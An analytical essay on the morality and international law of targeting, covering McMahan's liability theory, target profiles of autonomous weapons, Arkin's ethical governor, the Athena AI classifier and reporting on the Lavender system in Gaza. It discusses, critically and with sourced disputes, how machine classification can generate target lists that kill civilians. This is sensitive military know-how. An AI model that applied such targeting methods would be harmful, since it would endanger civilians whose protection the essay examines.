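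Benbaji and Statman reply that the terms of a role, like those of marriage, are fixed whatever its holder privately thinks. They apply this even to conscripts, whom they compare to a man who enters a boxing ring because he desperately needs money to save his child. Such a man, they argue, cannot complain when his opponent hits him. But in their example the opponent has nothing to do with the man's plight, whereas the German army caused the Pole's. They can still answer that the blame belongs to the German state and not to its soldiers. That answer assumes the division of responsibility that McMahan rejects, so the boxing case adds little support for that division.

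A review of *War by Agreement* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that the citizens of an authoritarian state have not authorised their rulers to sign away their right to life. *Ethics, Force, and Power* argues that the theory treats war between decent states as the standard case, when states should take wars against indecent states as their model.

### One morality and another law

McMahan thinks the law should differ from his theory. He distinguishes the "deep" morality of war, which determines who is liable to be killed, from the laws of war, which exist to limit the damage. In *The Sources and Status of Just War Principles* (2007), he explains why the two must differ. Most soldiers believe their cause is just, so those who are wrong will also do whatever the law permits to those who are right. No court can yet rule with authority on which side's cause is just. A law that banned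 fighting for both sides would deny self-defence to the people who are entitled to it. The law therefore has to let soldiers on both sides kill each other, although in McMahan's view this permits some of them to kill the innocent.

The complete ban on attacking civilians has a similar basis. McMahan compares it to a general ban on guns, which would sometimes disarm someone with a good reason to shoot but would make innocent people safer overall. If armies were allowed to attack liable civilians, they would soon attack innocent ones too.

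McMahan and his critics agree on most of what the law should say, but they disagree about a soldier who fights for an unjust cause and obeys the laws of war. Benbaji and Statman hold that he has a right to kill enemy soldiers, while McMahan holds that he acts wrongly, though he may have an excuse. The disagreement matters in practice because a soldier who sees his permission to kill as merely legal has a reason to ask whether he should fight at all. McMahan also thinks the law might withdraw that permission from the unjust side if an impartial court could one day reliably judge whether wars are just.

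### The valley, with a just side and an unjust side

Suppose first that the rebels began the war to expel a minority from the valley, and the government is fighting to protect that minority. Then suppose instead that the government is expelling the minority and the rebels are resisting. The table compares the conventional view, which gives the same answers in both wars, with McMahan's account.

| Person | Conventional view, in either war | Liability if the government's cause is just | Liability if the rebels' cause is just |
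|---|---|---|---|
| Guard | Open to attack | Probably liable, though less so if the rebels forced him to join | Not liable |
| Tax clerk | Protected | Probably not liable, unless she helped to bring the war about | Not liable |
| Villager | Open to attack during his ammunition runs | Probably liable for his runs, unless he could not have known what he carried | Not liable |
| Wounded fighter | Protected | Not liable, except perhaps if his survival would endanger others | Not liable |

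In the second war, none of the four is a legitimate target for the army. The soldiers the guard fires at are liable, but he is not, even while he is firing, provided he is defending people against expulsion and not, say, murdering captives.

In the first war, the two views differ mostly in borderline cases. If the clerk had persuaded the rebel leaders to start the expulsions, she would resemble the United Fruit executives and could be more responsible than the guard, though the law would still protect her. The villager remains responsible after he returns to his field. If the army knew he would drive on Thursday and had no other way to stop the shells, McMahan's account could allow it to kill him on Wednesday. The account would forbid this if soldiers could block the road instead.

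The wounded man's case is the most uncomfortable. McMahan argues that soldiers deep in enemy territory might be morally permitted to kill prisoners from the unjust side if keeping or releasing them would put the captors in grave danger. He thinks such prisoners are protected only by convention, though everyone has reason to respect it. A wounded rebel from the unjust side might be in the same position if he could still give the soldiers away. A wounded man on the just side keeps his moral right to life in addition to the conventional protection.

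The contractual defence applies less clearly to the guard than the table suggests. Benbaji and Statman consider an unjust invasion of Nicaragua, which has an army, and of Costa Rica, which has none. On their account, the invaders may kill Nicaraguan soldiers but not Costa Rican civilians who take up arms as individuals, because those civilians never accepted the soldier's role. The guard could resemble either group, since his side might have commanders and follow rules, as an army does, or might be a band of neighbours with rifles. In the second war, whether killing him wrongs him could therefore depend on how well organised his side is.

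### What a system that tracked liability would need to know

A targeting system built on McMahan's account would need information about whose cause is just, what each person contributed, what excuses they have, and how much killing them would reduce the danger. Lazar adds each person's history, beliefs, intentions and capacity for responsible choice, and concludes that no army could find all this out. He points out that pilots and gunners aim at coordinates rather than individuals. A separate objection, based partly on dignity, is that machines should not select people at all.

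Surveillance may have weakened part of that argument. Analysts who follow a phone for months can learn more about the villager than a gunner could learn about the men in the opposite trench. But they learn mainly about his contribution, since his journeys look the same on a map whether he volunteered for them or is making them because the rebels are holding his son.

Better information about contributions also creates a danger. Lazar's low bar for liability remains largely a thought experiment as long as nobody can trace who helped pay for which shell. But if software scored every adult in the valley on how much they had helped the rebels, a military could use that bar to draw up a target list.

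No sensor can detect a just cause, so somebody would have to enter it, and each side would enter its own cause as just. The government's system would then treat every rebel fighter as a possible target and none of its own soldiers, while a rebel system would do the opposite. Within each army, the entry would be the same for every enemy, so it could not distinguish one from another. The system would have to distinguish them by contribution and excuse alone, and people trying to win a war would decide how much each counted. They would be tempted to discount the excuses of enemy conscripts and inflate the contributions of enemy civilians. The resulting target list could easily be longer than one based on status.

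The 95 per cent figure depends on this entry because it applies only if the enemy's cause really is unjust. Suppose that half of the armies that believe their cause is just are in fact fighting opponents who are in the right, and that the opposing forces are all the same size. Then only 47.5 per cent of the soldiers they face are liable, but every one of those armies would still use the 95 per cent figure.

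### Is a status rule arbitrary?

The guard carries the same rifle and stands at the same gate in both wars, and a system that identified targets by status would flag him both times. It would be correct about the law in each war, but if McMahan is right, in the second it would be directing the army to attack a man who had kept his right to life.

Status works much better than moral liability as a rule for armies that all believe they are in the right. Armies can apply it without establishing who started the war, and it gives neither side a reason to rank the other's civilians by guilt. McMahan rejects status as an account of who is liable, but still wants the law to keep something very close to it. The case for status as the best workable rule seems strong, but it rests on how armies would apply a rule that drew finer distinctions. It gives no reason to think that everyone who may be attacked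 under the rule has forfeited the right not to be killed.

The ban on attacking civilians has firmer support than the permission to attack every combatant. McMahan defends that permission only because the law cannot deny it to combatants fighting for an unjust cause without also denying it to those fighting for a just one. Armies do not have to attack everyone they lawfully may, so commanders could leave conscripts who are likely to surrender off a target list. A system that nominates people solely because they belong to enemy forces makes every enemy combatant a potential target. Commanders could require further conditions besides membership without weakening the protection of civilians.

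Benbaji and Statman's argument depends on rules that both sides can check. Enemies can often agree afterwards on whether a dead man was in uniform. But if an army infers membership from a secret pattern of calls and journeys, the other side cannot tell whether the army kept to the rule or killed whomever it liked, and may retaliate. The argument for status is therefore weakest in wars like the one in the valley, where nobody wears a uniform and an army has the most use for software that estimates status.

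## How is a legal category turned into something a machine can match?

An army writes its targeting rules in legal or military terms, such as "enemy air-defence radar", but a weapon's sensors measure pressure, heat, light or radio waves. Before the weapon can apply a rule, somebody has to choose measurements that stand in for the rule's terms. Those measurements make up the weapon's target profile.

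Richard Moyes examines this step in *Target Profiles* (2019), a discussion paper for Article 36, a British organisation that promotes public scrutiny of weapons. He starts from the difference between attacking a place and attacking a kind of thing. A gunner who fires a shell picks a place and a time, believing that the target will be there. The target can be anything, and the shell needs no description of it. A soldier who lays a mine does not know when it will explode or who will set it off. The mine's designers have described a kind of thing in advance, and the mine explodes when its sensor readings fit that description.

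The description a machine matches can be as short as a single weight threshold. A common type of anti-personnel mine explodes when something weighing more than 10 kilograms presses on it. Its designers meant it for enemy soldiers, but a pressure plate measures only pressure, so they had to use weight as a proxy for being an enemy soldier. As a result, farmers, children and goats can also set it off. An anti-vehicle mine uses the same proxy with a higher threshold, about 150 kilograms, which a person on foot will not usually trigger but a school bus will.

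### Profiles that are too wide or too narrow

A target profile should match the things in an area that the attacker wants to attack and is legally allowed to. It is too wide if it also matches other things, and too narrow if it misses some of the things it should match. Many profiles are both. For example, an anti-vehicle mine's profile matches tractors but misses an enemy soldier on a bicycle.

A target profile can miss real targets or match things that aren't targets, and designers can usually reduce one fault only by making the other worse, as with a confidence threshold. Article 36 points out that commanders must also be stricter about where they use a cruder profile, which misses fewer real targets but makes more false matches.

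How much a wide profile matters depends on what else is nearby. Moyes gives the example of a commander who wants to destroy armoured vehicles and uses a weapon that homes in on engine heat. Suppose the weapon makes a single strike and is equally likely to hit any vehicle in its area. If the area contains six armoured vehicles and one civilian car, the chance of hitting an armoured vehicle is six in seven, or 86 per cent. If the same six vehicles are on a road with 14 civilian cars, the chance falls to 30 per cent, even though the profile is the same.

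The ICRC concludes that a commander who activates a weapon against a type of military troop carrier launches an indiscriminate attack if civilian vehicles in the area could reasonably be expected to trigger the weapon. The attack is also indiscriminate if the commander doesn't know what else could trigger it.

A commander depends on whoever tested the weapon to know which objects match its target profile. If engineers test a heat-seeking profile only on armoured vehicles, the tests will all succeed, and the commander may conclude that the weapon can distinguish armoured vehicles from other objects. But the tests have shown only that armoured vehicles match the profile. To find out what else matches it, the engineers would also have to test it on buses, tractors and ambulances.

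Machine learning makes such testing harder. A person can work out what might weigh more than 150 kilograms, but a learned profile may match things that look nothing like the target to a person, so testers cannot easily guess which objects to try. If the labels in the training data are guesses, as they may be on a list of suspected people, even a perfect match with the labels is weak evidence that the system identifies the category correctly.

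### Matching a radar signal and matching a picture

Sari compares two weapons whose target profiles relate very differently to the legal category. One is modelled on the Harpy, the loitering munition that searches for radar signals. The other is modelled on the SPICE-250, a guided munition made by the Israeli company Rafael, which uses a camera and target-recognition software.

An air-defence radar performs its military function by sending out signals, and the Harpy detects those signals. Sari writes that the feature it matches "defines the category". The proxy can hardly differ from the legal property, because a radar that hid its signals could no longer find aircraft.

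Even this profile does not exactly match the legal category. It is too narrow because the Harpy breaks off its attack if the radar stops transmitting before impact, although a silent military radar is still a military objective. Radar crews can therefore protect themselves by switching off. The profile could also be too wide. A signal can identify the type of radar without showing who owns it, so if a neutral neighbour had bought the same model, its radar might match too. The weapon's users have to limit attacks to hostile radars themselves, by choosing which signatures to put in the library and where to send the weapon.

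The SPICE-250 recognizes targets by their appearance. According to Rafael, its software learns the characteristics of a type of target before the strike, and the weapon compares them with its camera images as it approaches. In standard use, a person chooses the type and assigns a particular target to each weapon. Rafael leaves users to set their own policy on whether the weapon may attack something else if it cannot find its assigned target. The company has said it may later add automatic selection of a secondary target.

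Sari therefore asks what would follow if an armed force delegated more to a weapon of this kind. He imagines sending it to search an area for mobile air-defence systems and self-propelled guns whose positions nobody knows. The weapon would classify the objects it found, rank those that matched, choose one, and track it until the strike.

The legal question is whether the object is an enemy gun, but the model has learned whatever visual pattern best separated the guns in its training pictures from everything else. That pattern might be the barrel and the turret. If most of the training pictures showed guns under camouflage nets, the pattern might partly be the nets, and a farmer's netted haystack would then score too high. How far anyone can rely on the match depends, as Sari puts it, on how well the proxy, here the visual pattern, tracks the legal property, and the physical features of a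 gun don't guarantee that it does.

### Who carries out each part of verification?

The treaty rule on target verification applies to "the objectives to be attacked". Sari divides the duty into four parts:

- Information gathering means collecting evidence about the possible target and its surroundings.
- Reliability assessment means judging how far to trust that evidence.
- Legal characterisation means deciding whether the facts make the object a military objective.
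- Individuation means confirming that the object the weapon is about to hit is the one the other three parts were about.

Only legal characterisation appears expressly in the treaty. Sari derives the rest from what verification involves. Verifying a claim requires evidence and a judgement of how good that evidence is. The treaty's rules on doubt would make no sense if attackers never had to make that judgement. Individuation, or identifying the particular object, follows from the wording, because "the objectives to be attacked" are particular things rather than types. An attacker can know that rocket launchers are military objectives without knowing whether the shape on the screen is a rocket launcher or a lorry.

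When people select each target, individuation is the step that connects the target's file to an actual object. NATO's validation boards assess a target as its file describes it, sometimes weeks before the attack. Sari gives an example from the British military manual, in which an enemy headquarters stops being a military objective once the formation using it moves elsewhere. A file that was accurate when the board approved it could therefore be wrong by the day of the strike.

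In Sari's two cases, people and the weapon share the four parts as follows.

| Part of verification | Harpy-type weapon | SPICE-250-type weapon with wider delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | People choose the area and assemble the library of signals; the weapon detects signals | People define the types of target; the weapon searches the area and detects objects |
| Reliability assessment | People set the level of certainty; the weapon compares each signal with the library | People set the level of certainty; the weapon compares each object with learned profiles |
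| Legal characterisation | People, before launch | People, before launch, unless the weapon can change its own profiles or thresholds |
| Individuation | The weapon, when it confirms a match | The weapon, which also chooses among matches and tracks its choice until impact |

The Harpy itself has a fairly modest task. It applies one feature, and because it dives as soon as it confirms a match, it does not have to keep checking that it is still following the same object. The other weapon's task is harder because it relies on learned proxies and must keep track of an object between finding it and hitting it. If a self-propelled gun drives behind a barn, for example, the vehicle that comes out on the other side may be a different one.

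Sari also warns about weapons that keep learning during an operation. If the software adjusts a profile or a threshold, it partly remakes the legal decision that people made before launch, and nobody has reviewed the new version. Article 36 suggests banning profiles that change during use for much the same reason, since a commander cannot make a legal judgement about a profile that does not yet exist.

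The table shows that in both cases people complete the legal characterisation before launch, but they characterise a type of object rather than a particular one. They decide that self-propelled guns are military objectives without deciding whether any particular gun is one. The arrangement therefore works only if belonging to the type is enough to make the particular object a lawful target.

### Nature, location, purpose and use

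Under Additional Protocol I, an object can contribute to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use. In each case, attacking it must also offer a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time".

Warships, tanks and military radars contribute to military action by their nature. The features that make them recognisable are largely the ones that make them useful in war. Removing a tank's armour, tracks or gun would make it harder to recognise, but also much less useful in combat. An enemy can use camouflage or build decoys, but cannot easily make a working tank that looks like a bus. A profile can therefore follow the legal category quite closely.

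Location is different because it can make something a military objective without any change in the thing itself. A hill may become a lawful target because enemy troops are about to occupy it, but a sensor pointed at the hill would give the same readings as the day before. Only the army's position has changed, perhaps many kilometres away.

Use can change just as quickly, as it did for the truck that carried soldiers on Monday and a family on Tuesday. Adding detail to the profile does not solve this. Engineers could describe a hotel where troops are staying down to the last window, and the description would fit equally well the morning after the troops had left. (A stored list of buildings can go out of date in the same way, a problem that the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, in Iran, raises in its gravest form.)

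The ICRC argues that signs of military use depend too much on context, and are too open-ended, for a general profile to capture. If engineers wrote a profile that required military vehicles outside a hotel, it would exclude some hotels without troops, but it would match a hotel whose owner had called an army bomb-disposal team, or one where soldiers had stopped to ask for directions.

Purpose means intended future use. Suppose an army intercepts an order to move an enemy headquarters into an empty factory next week. The order may make the factory a military objective before any soldiers arrive, but a camera pointed at the factory cannot detect the order.

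Additional Protocol I also puts the burden of doubt on the attacker by presuming that an object normally used for civilian purposes, such as a house or a school, is not contributing to military action. A profile for houses that soldiers use would need enough evidence to overcome this presumption each time, and a match on the building's appearance would provide none.

A profile P usually stays the same from activation to strike. The category C also mostly stays the same for objects that are military by nature, but for other objects C can change while the weapon is in the air. This difference is the main reason the ICRC wants a treaty to limit the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature.

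Even for objects that are military by nature, matching the type is not enough, because destroying them must also offer a definite military advantage. A tank displayed outside a museum matches the type, but destroying it would normally offer no advantage. A crew climbing out of a working tank with their hands up are hors de combat, but their tank still fits the profile. Restricting targets to objects that are military by nature makes mistakes less likely, but somebody still has to check for cases like these.

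### When does the duty to verify end?

The ICRC holds that each time an autonomous weapon selects and strikes something, the attack began when a person activated the weapon. The rules on attack bind people, and no person intervenes in the weapon's choice of target once it is active, so people must finish their legal assessment before activating it. The ICRC cites as a precedent a 1996 treaty on landmines, which applies several of the rules on attack from the moment someone lays the mine.

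On this view, a commander who sent a Harpy-type weapon over a stretch of coast for two hours would have to consider every transmitter that might match the library during that time, and who might be standing near each one. That is feasible over an empty coast but close to impossible over a port.

Sari bases his objection, that at activation there is no particular object to verify, on both the wording of the treaty and judgments of the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. In *Strugar*, which concerned the shelling of the Old Town of Dubrovnik, it was not enough that enemy forces might have been somewhere inside the walls. The judges looked for credible intelligence about the specific target and found none. In *Dragomir Milošević*, the appeal judges did not accept that the kind of zone in which attacks took place made them lawful, and looked at who had come under fire in each incident.

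Sari then argues that the ICRC must give up its claim that a machine may never perform any part of a legal assessment. If only people may make these assessments, and part of the assessment can happen only after launch, when no person is involved, then no weapon that selects its own targets can ever be lawful. Some scholars accept this conclusion, but the ICRC does not, since it proposes to restrict many such weapons rather than ban them all. The treaty specifies who is responsible for verification but not what instruments they may use. In Sari's view, a weapon that holds its fire whenever its confidence falls below a suitable level gives effect to the presumption of civilian status.

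The ICRC has a better answer than Sari allows. If a commander knows that everything in the area that could match the profile will be a lawful target for the whole operation (all of P lies inside C), they also know that whatever the weapon hits will be a lawful target. The general judgement then covers the particular case, and no further legal judgement is needed when the weapon finds a match. This may hold for a weapon that responds only to the signature of an enemy warship, used in a stretch of sea where nothing else has a similar signature. Sari could reply that verification still means examining the object itself, but the examination could not change the result.

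The disagreement matters in practice when the commander is not sure that P lies inside C. The ICRC would forbid activation, while Sari would allow it if the weapon could tell lawful matches from unlawful ones reliably enough. The quality of the machine's classification therefore matters much more to Sari's position than to the ICRC's, since the ICRC tries to avoid relying on it at all.

The same disagreement extends to other precautions. Nobody can weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage of a strike without knowing what the weapon will hit and what is next to it. Sari sees three ways to deal with this. The weapon could send its information to a person who makes the assessment, which slows the attack. Programmers could try to automate the assessment, but there is wide agreement that current AI cannot make this judgement. Or they could make the weapon break off the attack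 whenever it detects a possible risk to civilians. This is technically easier but makes the weapon much less useful, and even less so if it must also avoid every risk to civilian buildings.

The ICRC warns that a technical feature such as automatic deactivation does not in itself satisfy the duty to take precautions. If another available weapon would let a person check the target before the strike, the attacker may have to use that one. Sari accepts that, other things being equal, people must do the checking where this is feasible and they would do it better. But he thinks human involvement may sometimes slow an attack so much that the loss clearly outweighs any added protection. In those cases he would let a sufficiently reliable machine perform all four parts of verification. The ICRC answers that choosing a fast weapon cannot excuse leaving out a check that a slower one would have allowed.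 This seems right as a general rule, because otherwise an army could avoid its duty to check targets by buying weapons that leave no time for it.

### Writing the law as rules

Engineers can also write legal rules directly into software. The best-known attempt is the "ethical governor" designed by the roboticist Ronald Arkin and his colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology. *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, 2009) describes it as a "bolt-on component" between a robot's planning software and its weapons. Any lethal action the planner proposes must pass through the governor, which can block it.

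The governor works from a set of constraints. Each has a logical form, which a computer can evaluate, and a description in words. Some constraints are prohibitions, drawn from the laws of war or from the rules of engagement for the mission. Others are obligations to use force. If F is the set of prohibitions and O the set of obligations, the governor lets a lethal action through only if

(no prohibition in F is breached) and (at least one obligation in O applies)

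Because both conditions must hold, the governor withholds force by default. A robot with no obligations in its list could never fire. The laws of war forbid certain attacks but do not order anyone to attack, so an obligation must come from elsewhere, such as mission orders. The governor is therefore stricter than the law, since it blocks a lawful attack that no order requires. When it blocks an action, it tells the operator which constraint was involved and notifies the planner, which can look for another plan.

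Written rules have an advantage over learned profiles because a military lawyer can read them, object to one, and have it changed. If the robot doesn't fire, the operator can also find out which rule stopped it. When a model scores a photograph at 0.93, the operator gets no comparable explanation.

According to its publisher, Routledge, Arkin's book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* argues that the first steps towards robots that behave more ethically than human soldiers are within reach. A robot that always applied its rules would not act out of fear or anger, as soldiers under fire can.

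Suppose an army uses a governor in the valley where the villager drives his truck. Its only prohibition is against attacking vehicles with a medical emblem, and its only obligation is to destroy vehicles taking ammunition to the front. If the villager is carrying ammunition, the governor allows the attack. If he is carrying rice, the obligation does not apply, and the governor blocks the attack. If rebels paint a red crescent on an ammunition truck, the prohibition blocks the attack, even though the rebels are abusing the emblem. Now suppose mud covers the emblem on an ambulance, and the robot's software labels it an ammunition truck. The software has recorded no emblem, so the prohibition does not apply, the obligation appears to, and the governor allows the attack. The governor applies its two rules correctly in all four cases, but in the last one the wrong label leads it to let the robot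 kill the patients.

### The rules need facts

Spiegel (2024), in *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence*, makes this objection more generally. A coded rule can apply only after something has classified the people and objects in front of the robot, and that judgement depends on the situation and does not follow from the rules. Telling civilians from fighters who wear no uniform is extremely difficult even for people, and the governor contains no new way of doing it.

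Small errors in classification also add up. Suppose a decision depends on five facts, such as whether the vehicle carries ammunition and whether anyone nearby has surrendered. If the software gets each fact right 95 per cent of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets all five right only 77 per cent of the time. Some mistakes would only make the robot hold its fire, but others could lead to an unlawful attack.

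Arkin's design withholds force by default, which protects against only one kind of mistake. If the software misses something that would require an attack, the robot does not fire. But if it misses something that would forbid an attack, the prohibition is not triggered and the robot may fire. Designers could guard against this second mistake by requiring positive evidence that nobody protected is present, though in a town the robot would then hardly ever fire.

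Despite this objection, the governor could still stop an attack on a hospital that the robot had correctly recognised as a hospital, whether the plan came from a software fault or a reckless order. The value of this safeguard depends on why civilians die. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (Devitt, Scholz and colleagues, 2023) cites an analysis of more than 2,000 incidents of civilian casualties involving armed forces that were trying to comply with IHL. In some cases, commanders had knowingly accepted the harm in exchange for a military gain. In the vast majority, someone had missed signs that civilians were present or mistaken civilians for fighters.

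For armed forces like these, a governor addresses the smaller part of the problem. It would address more of the problem in forces that break the law on purpose, but those forces have little reason to install one.

### Recognising only what is protected

If misidentification is the main danger, software might help most by recognising people and objects that must not be attacked. An Australian system called Athena AI takes this approach. *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a classifier that looks for non-combatants, protected symbols, and signs of surrender or injury. When it finds one, it alerts an operator that the person or object cannot be targeted, but it does not decide whom to attack. The project builds on a 2018 proposal by Jai Galliott and Jason Scholz for a "minimally just" use of AI in weapons.

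The developers began with scenarios from a former military legal officer, each involving a difficult decision with limited intelligence. Workshops with philosophers, lawyers and human-factors experts then produced a 70-page legal and ethical framework, which the team reviews every six months. The operator can see a confidence level for each classification, along with figures such as the probability of blast damage.

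A protective classifier is attractive because its mistakes are less dangerous than those of a target profile. If a target profile matches the wrong truck, the people in it may die. If a protective classifier raises a false alarm, an attack is delayed or called off. If it misses a protected person, that person is in no more danger than they would be without the classifier, provided the operator still checks as carefully.

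Such help would be useful because existing protections fail even when people have followed the rules. Devitt and colleagues describe the US attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Afghanistan in 2015 and several attacks on hospitals in Yemen by the Saudi-led coalition. The hospitals had told the armed forces where they were, displayed a red crescent, and were on no-strike lists, which record places that forces must not attack. Most of the attacks in Yemen, like the one in Afghanistan, happened when forces were responding to events at short notice, and Devitt and colleagues observe that the usual planning checks may not suit such operations. Painted emblems may also go unseen because many pilots use infrared sensors, which may not show coloured markings.

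The infrared problem would affect software too, because a classifier cannot detect a red crescent that does not show up in the image. Devitt and colleagues therefore propose a shared network in which hospitals, aid organisations and armed forces exchange digital messages about protected sites, and software compares reports from different sources. They acknowledge that enemies could try to deceive such software, that algorithms go out of date as conditions change, and that communications in war zones often fail.

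Article 36's more basic objection is that such software can weaken the presumption of civilian status. The software needs a profile of protected things, and that profile can be too narrow, just as a target profile can. Many kinds of vehicle can serve as an ambulance, and their markings are not always visible. If armed forces come to assume they may attack anything the software does not recognise as protected, civilians will have to prove their status.

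Suppose 100 people in a village are protected from attack, and 15 of them show a sign that a camera can recognise, such as a medical armband, a bandage or raised hands. A classifier that detects these signs perfectly will find those 15 but not the other 85. An operator who takes the absence of an alert as clearance to attack will therefore overlook most of the protected people in the village.

Athena AI's list does include non-combatants in general. Unlike the other labels, this one refers to a legal status that often has no visible sign. The rebels' tax clerk looks much like any other woman in an office, and Roberson and colleagues do not explain which features would identify her as a non-combatant. If the software relied on clothing or the absence of a weapon, it would be using proxies again, and an off-duty fighter would share them.

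Even surrender can be ambiguous. The ICRC notes that some states, including France and Belgium, regard a white flag as a sign of surrender, while others, including the United States and Canada, regard it as a request to talk. A protective system can alert the operator in either case, since a false alarm does little harm. A system that had to decide whether the person was still a lawful target would find it harder to avoid choosing between the two meanings.

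Moyes also worries that if a system worked fairly well, commanders might approve attacks in places they would once have considered too uncertain, trusting the software to detect any civilians. The number of attacks could rise, and total harm with it, even if each attack harmed fewer civilians. If the software halved the civilian deaths per attack and commanders approved three times as many attacks, civilian deaths would increase by half.

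Article 36 suggests that commanders should estimate the expected civilian harm as if they did not have the protective software. The software would keep most of its benefit, because an alert could still stop an attack, but commanders could not use the prospect of an alert to justify attacking. Roberson and colleagues stress that people remain legally and ethically responsible for decisions made with Athena AI, and that operators need training in when to trust it. Responsibility and training do not prevent the effect that Moyes describes, because a responsible, well-trained commander could still reasonably take more risks with a better tool.

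The objection is weaker where few protected things are likely to appear and all of them are easy to recognise. Moyes gives the example of a ship's missile-defence system that stops firing when it detects the radar signature of an aircraft about to cross its line of fire. He considers this manageable, as long as the crew do not use it as a reason to leave the system running unattended.

### What became of the projects

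The US Army funded Arkin's work. In Paul Hyman's article for *Communications of the ACM*, Arkin said he did not know whether the Department of Defense intended to use it. "You just finish the project, hand it in, and get little or no feedback," he said, though the department was still talking to him.

Researchers have done more with the idea. The Georgia Tech Mobile Robot Lab lists a later paper on an "ethical adaptor", which changes a robot's behaviour on the basis of moral emotions. One of the demonstrations accompanying Hyman's article is about building guilt into a robot. Arkin told Robohub, a robotics website, that his team had also developed an "intervening" ethical governor for health care. Classification may well be easier there, since the people are usually known in advance and seldom have a reason to deceive the robot.

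Devitt and colleagues present their network as a concept that still needs trials. They point to a similar system that USAID, the US aid agency, was developing to show more clearly where civilians are. Athena AI was closer to use by 2022, when its developers were testing it and independent researchers were evaluating how well people worked with it. Before relying on it, a commander would need to know how often it misses someone who is surrendering, and how often operators treat a missing alert as permission to attack. The article by Roberson and colleagues, some of whom developed the system, gives no figure for either.

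## What does a system learn when it is trained to find members of an enemy group?

No sensor can detect membership of an armed group. Sensors can identify a radar by its signals and a self-propelled gun by its shape, but a fighter without a uniform looks like his neighbours. Software for finding such fighters has to use data such as their phone calls, contacts and journeys. The best-known example is Lavender, which the Israeli military has used in its war in Gaza.

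Abraham (2024) revealed the system in *Lavender*, published in +972 Magazine, an online magazine run by Israeli and Palestinian journalists. His account relies mainly on six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI to find targets during the war. The military disputes much of what they said. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from the London defence think tank RUSI, notes that outsiders cannot fully check such reports unless the military gives them access to its systems.

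### What the officers described

According to the officers, Lavender processes surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It rates nearly everyone from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to be active in the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. The military supplied data on known operatives, and the system rates other people by how closely their characteristics match those of the operatives.

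Four of the officers said that Lavender had marked some 37,000 people as suspected militants, most of them junior. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. described this as the peak, and said the number depended on how high a rating the army required. On days when targets ran short, he said, the army attacked people with lower ratings, because superiors kept demanding more targets. When the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the list included police officers and civil defence workers, who do rescue work.

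At first the army used the ratings only as an aid. About two weeks into the war, the officers said, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred flagged people by hand and found the system 90 per cent accurate. The army then let officers adopt the list without examining the intelligence behind it. For junior suspects, the only remaining check was that the target was a man, since the military wings have no women. B. spent about 20 seconds on each name, a rate at which one person could clear all 37,000 in 26 eight-hour days.

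A mistaken rating could lead to the deaths of many people besides the person rated. The officers said the army routinely attacked these suspects at home, usually at night. Two of the officers said the army was willing to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior operative.

### What the military says

The military denies using AI in this way. In a statement that the Guardian published in full as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it calls Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and says it has no AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist".

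The Israel Defense Forces (IDF, 2024) give more detail in *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing*, last updated in October 2026. They say that an analyst must independently examine the evidence about each person, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the result, and a commander then decides whether to strike. According to the IDF, an entry in the database is never enough on its own to make someone a target, and expected civilian harm is weighed separately for each strike, never by category.

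Some of the evidence against the denial does not depend on anonymous sources. In a 2023 lecture, the head of data science at Unit 8200, the military's signals intelligence unit, described a tool that uses machine learning "for finding new terrorists". Human Rights Watch (2024) concludes in a question-and-answer document on Israeli digital tools that this was either Lavender or a tool built on the same technology. Abraham obtained the slides, which show a system that learns the features of known Hamas operatives and rates other Palestinians by how closely they resemble them. The lecturer said the unit ranked the results and set the threshold, but that people "of flesh and blood" made the decisions.

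The conflict may be partly about wording. If Lavender stores ratings that another program produces, calling it "simply a database" would be accurate but wouldn't explain how the ratings are made. The wider claim that the military has no system for predicting who is a terrorist is harder to reconcile with the lecture, unless the military had stopped using the tool by April 2024.

The two sides also disagree about the human check. The written procedure requires an independent examination of each person, but the officers say they did not make one in the first weeks of the war. Soldiers can ignore a procedure, so its existence doesn't disprove the officers' account. However, testimony from six unnamed officers cannot establish how every targeting unit behaved.

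### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Later disclosures say more about the context in which Lavender was used than about Lavender itself. In August 2025, +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians* reported on an intelligence database that listed about 8,900 operatives as killed, 7,330 certainly and 1,570 probably. A source familiar with the database said that a specific piece of intelligence supported each death listed as certain. The 83 per cent figure covers deaths from every kind of attack, so it is not an error rate for Lavender.

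In September 2025, Microsoft cut off Unit 8200's access to cloud services. The Guardian had reported that the military was using phone calls collected through mass surveillance in Gaza and the West Bank to find bombing targets. The report fits the officers' description of the inputs, but it doesn't show how the calls were turned into ratings.

Schwarz, a sociologist, drew on interviews with Israeli reserve officers who knew the targeting systems. They insisted that the software only ranked candidates for human analysts. One said that analysts distrusted bare probabilities and wanted an explanation that made sense of them, and that the military had abandoned an enormous number of systems because users did not believe the output. This is hard to reconcile with B.'s figure of 20 seconds, though the two men may have been describing different systems or different months. Schwarz also cites a 2025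 news report that officers found the software had treated a list of school pupils taking an exam as a list of possible militants, an error that could have made targets of about 1,000 teenagers. Someone was evidently checking some of the output, but such reports would not include the errors that nobody caught.

In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview about their 2026 legal analysis of Lavender, Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak argue that the system violates IHL. Much of the legal argument depends on whose account of the human checks is right, but that dispute doesn't affect what a model of this kind can learn.

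### The labels decide what the model learns

A model trained on the label "known member of Hamas" learns whatever separates known members from everyone else in the data. Members phone each other, meet in the same places and belong to the same chat groups. But a fighter's brother also phones him, and a policeman employed by the Hamas government may share a chat group with several fighters. The officers told Abraham that Lavender had wrongly flagged police and civil defence workers, relatives of militants, people with the same name and nickname as an operative, and people using a phone that an operative once owned.

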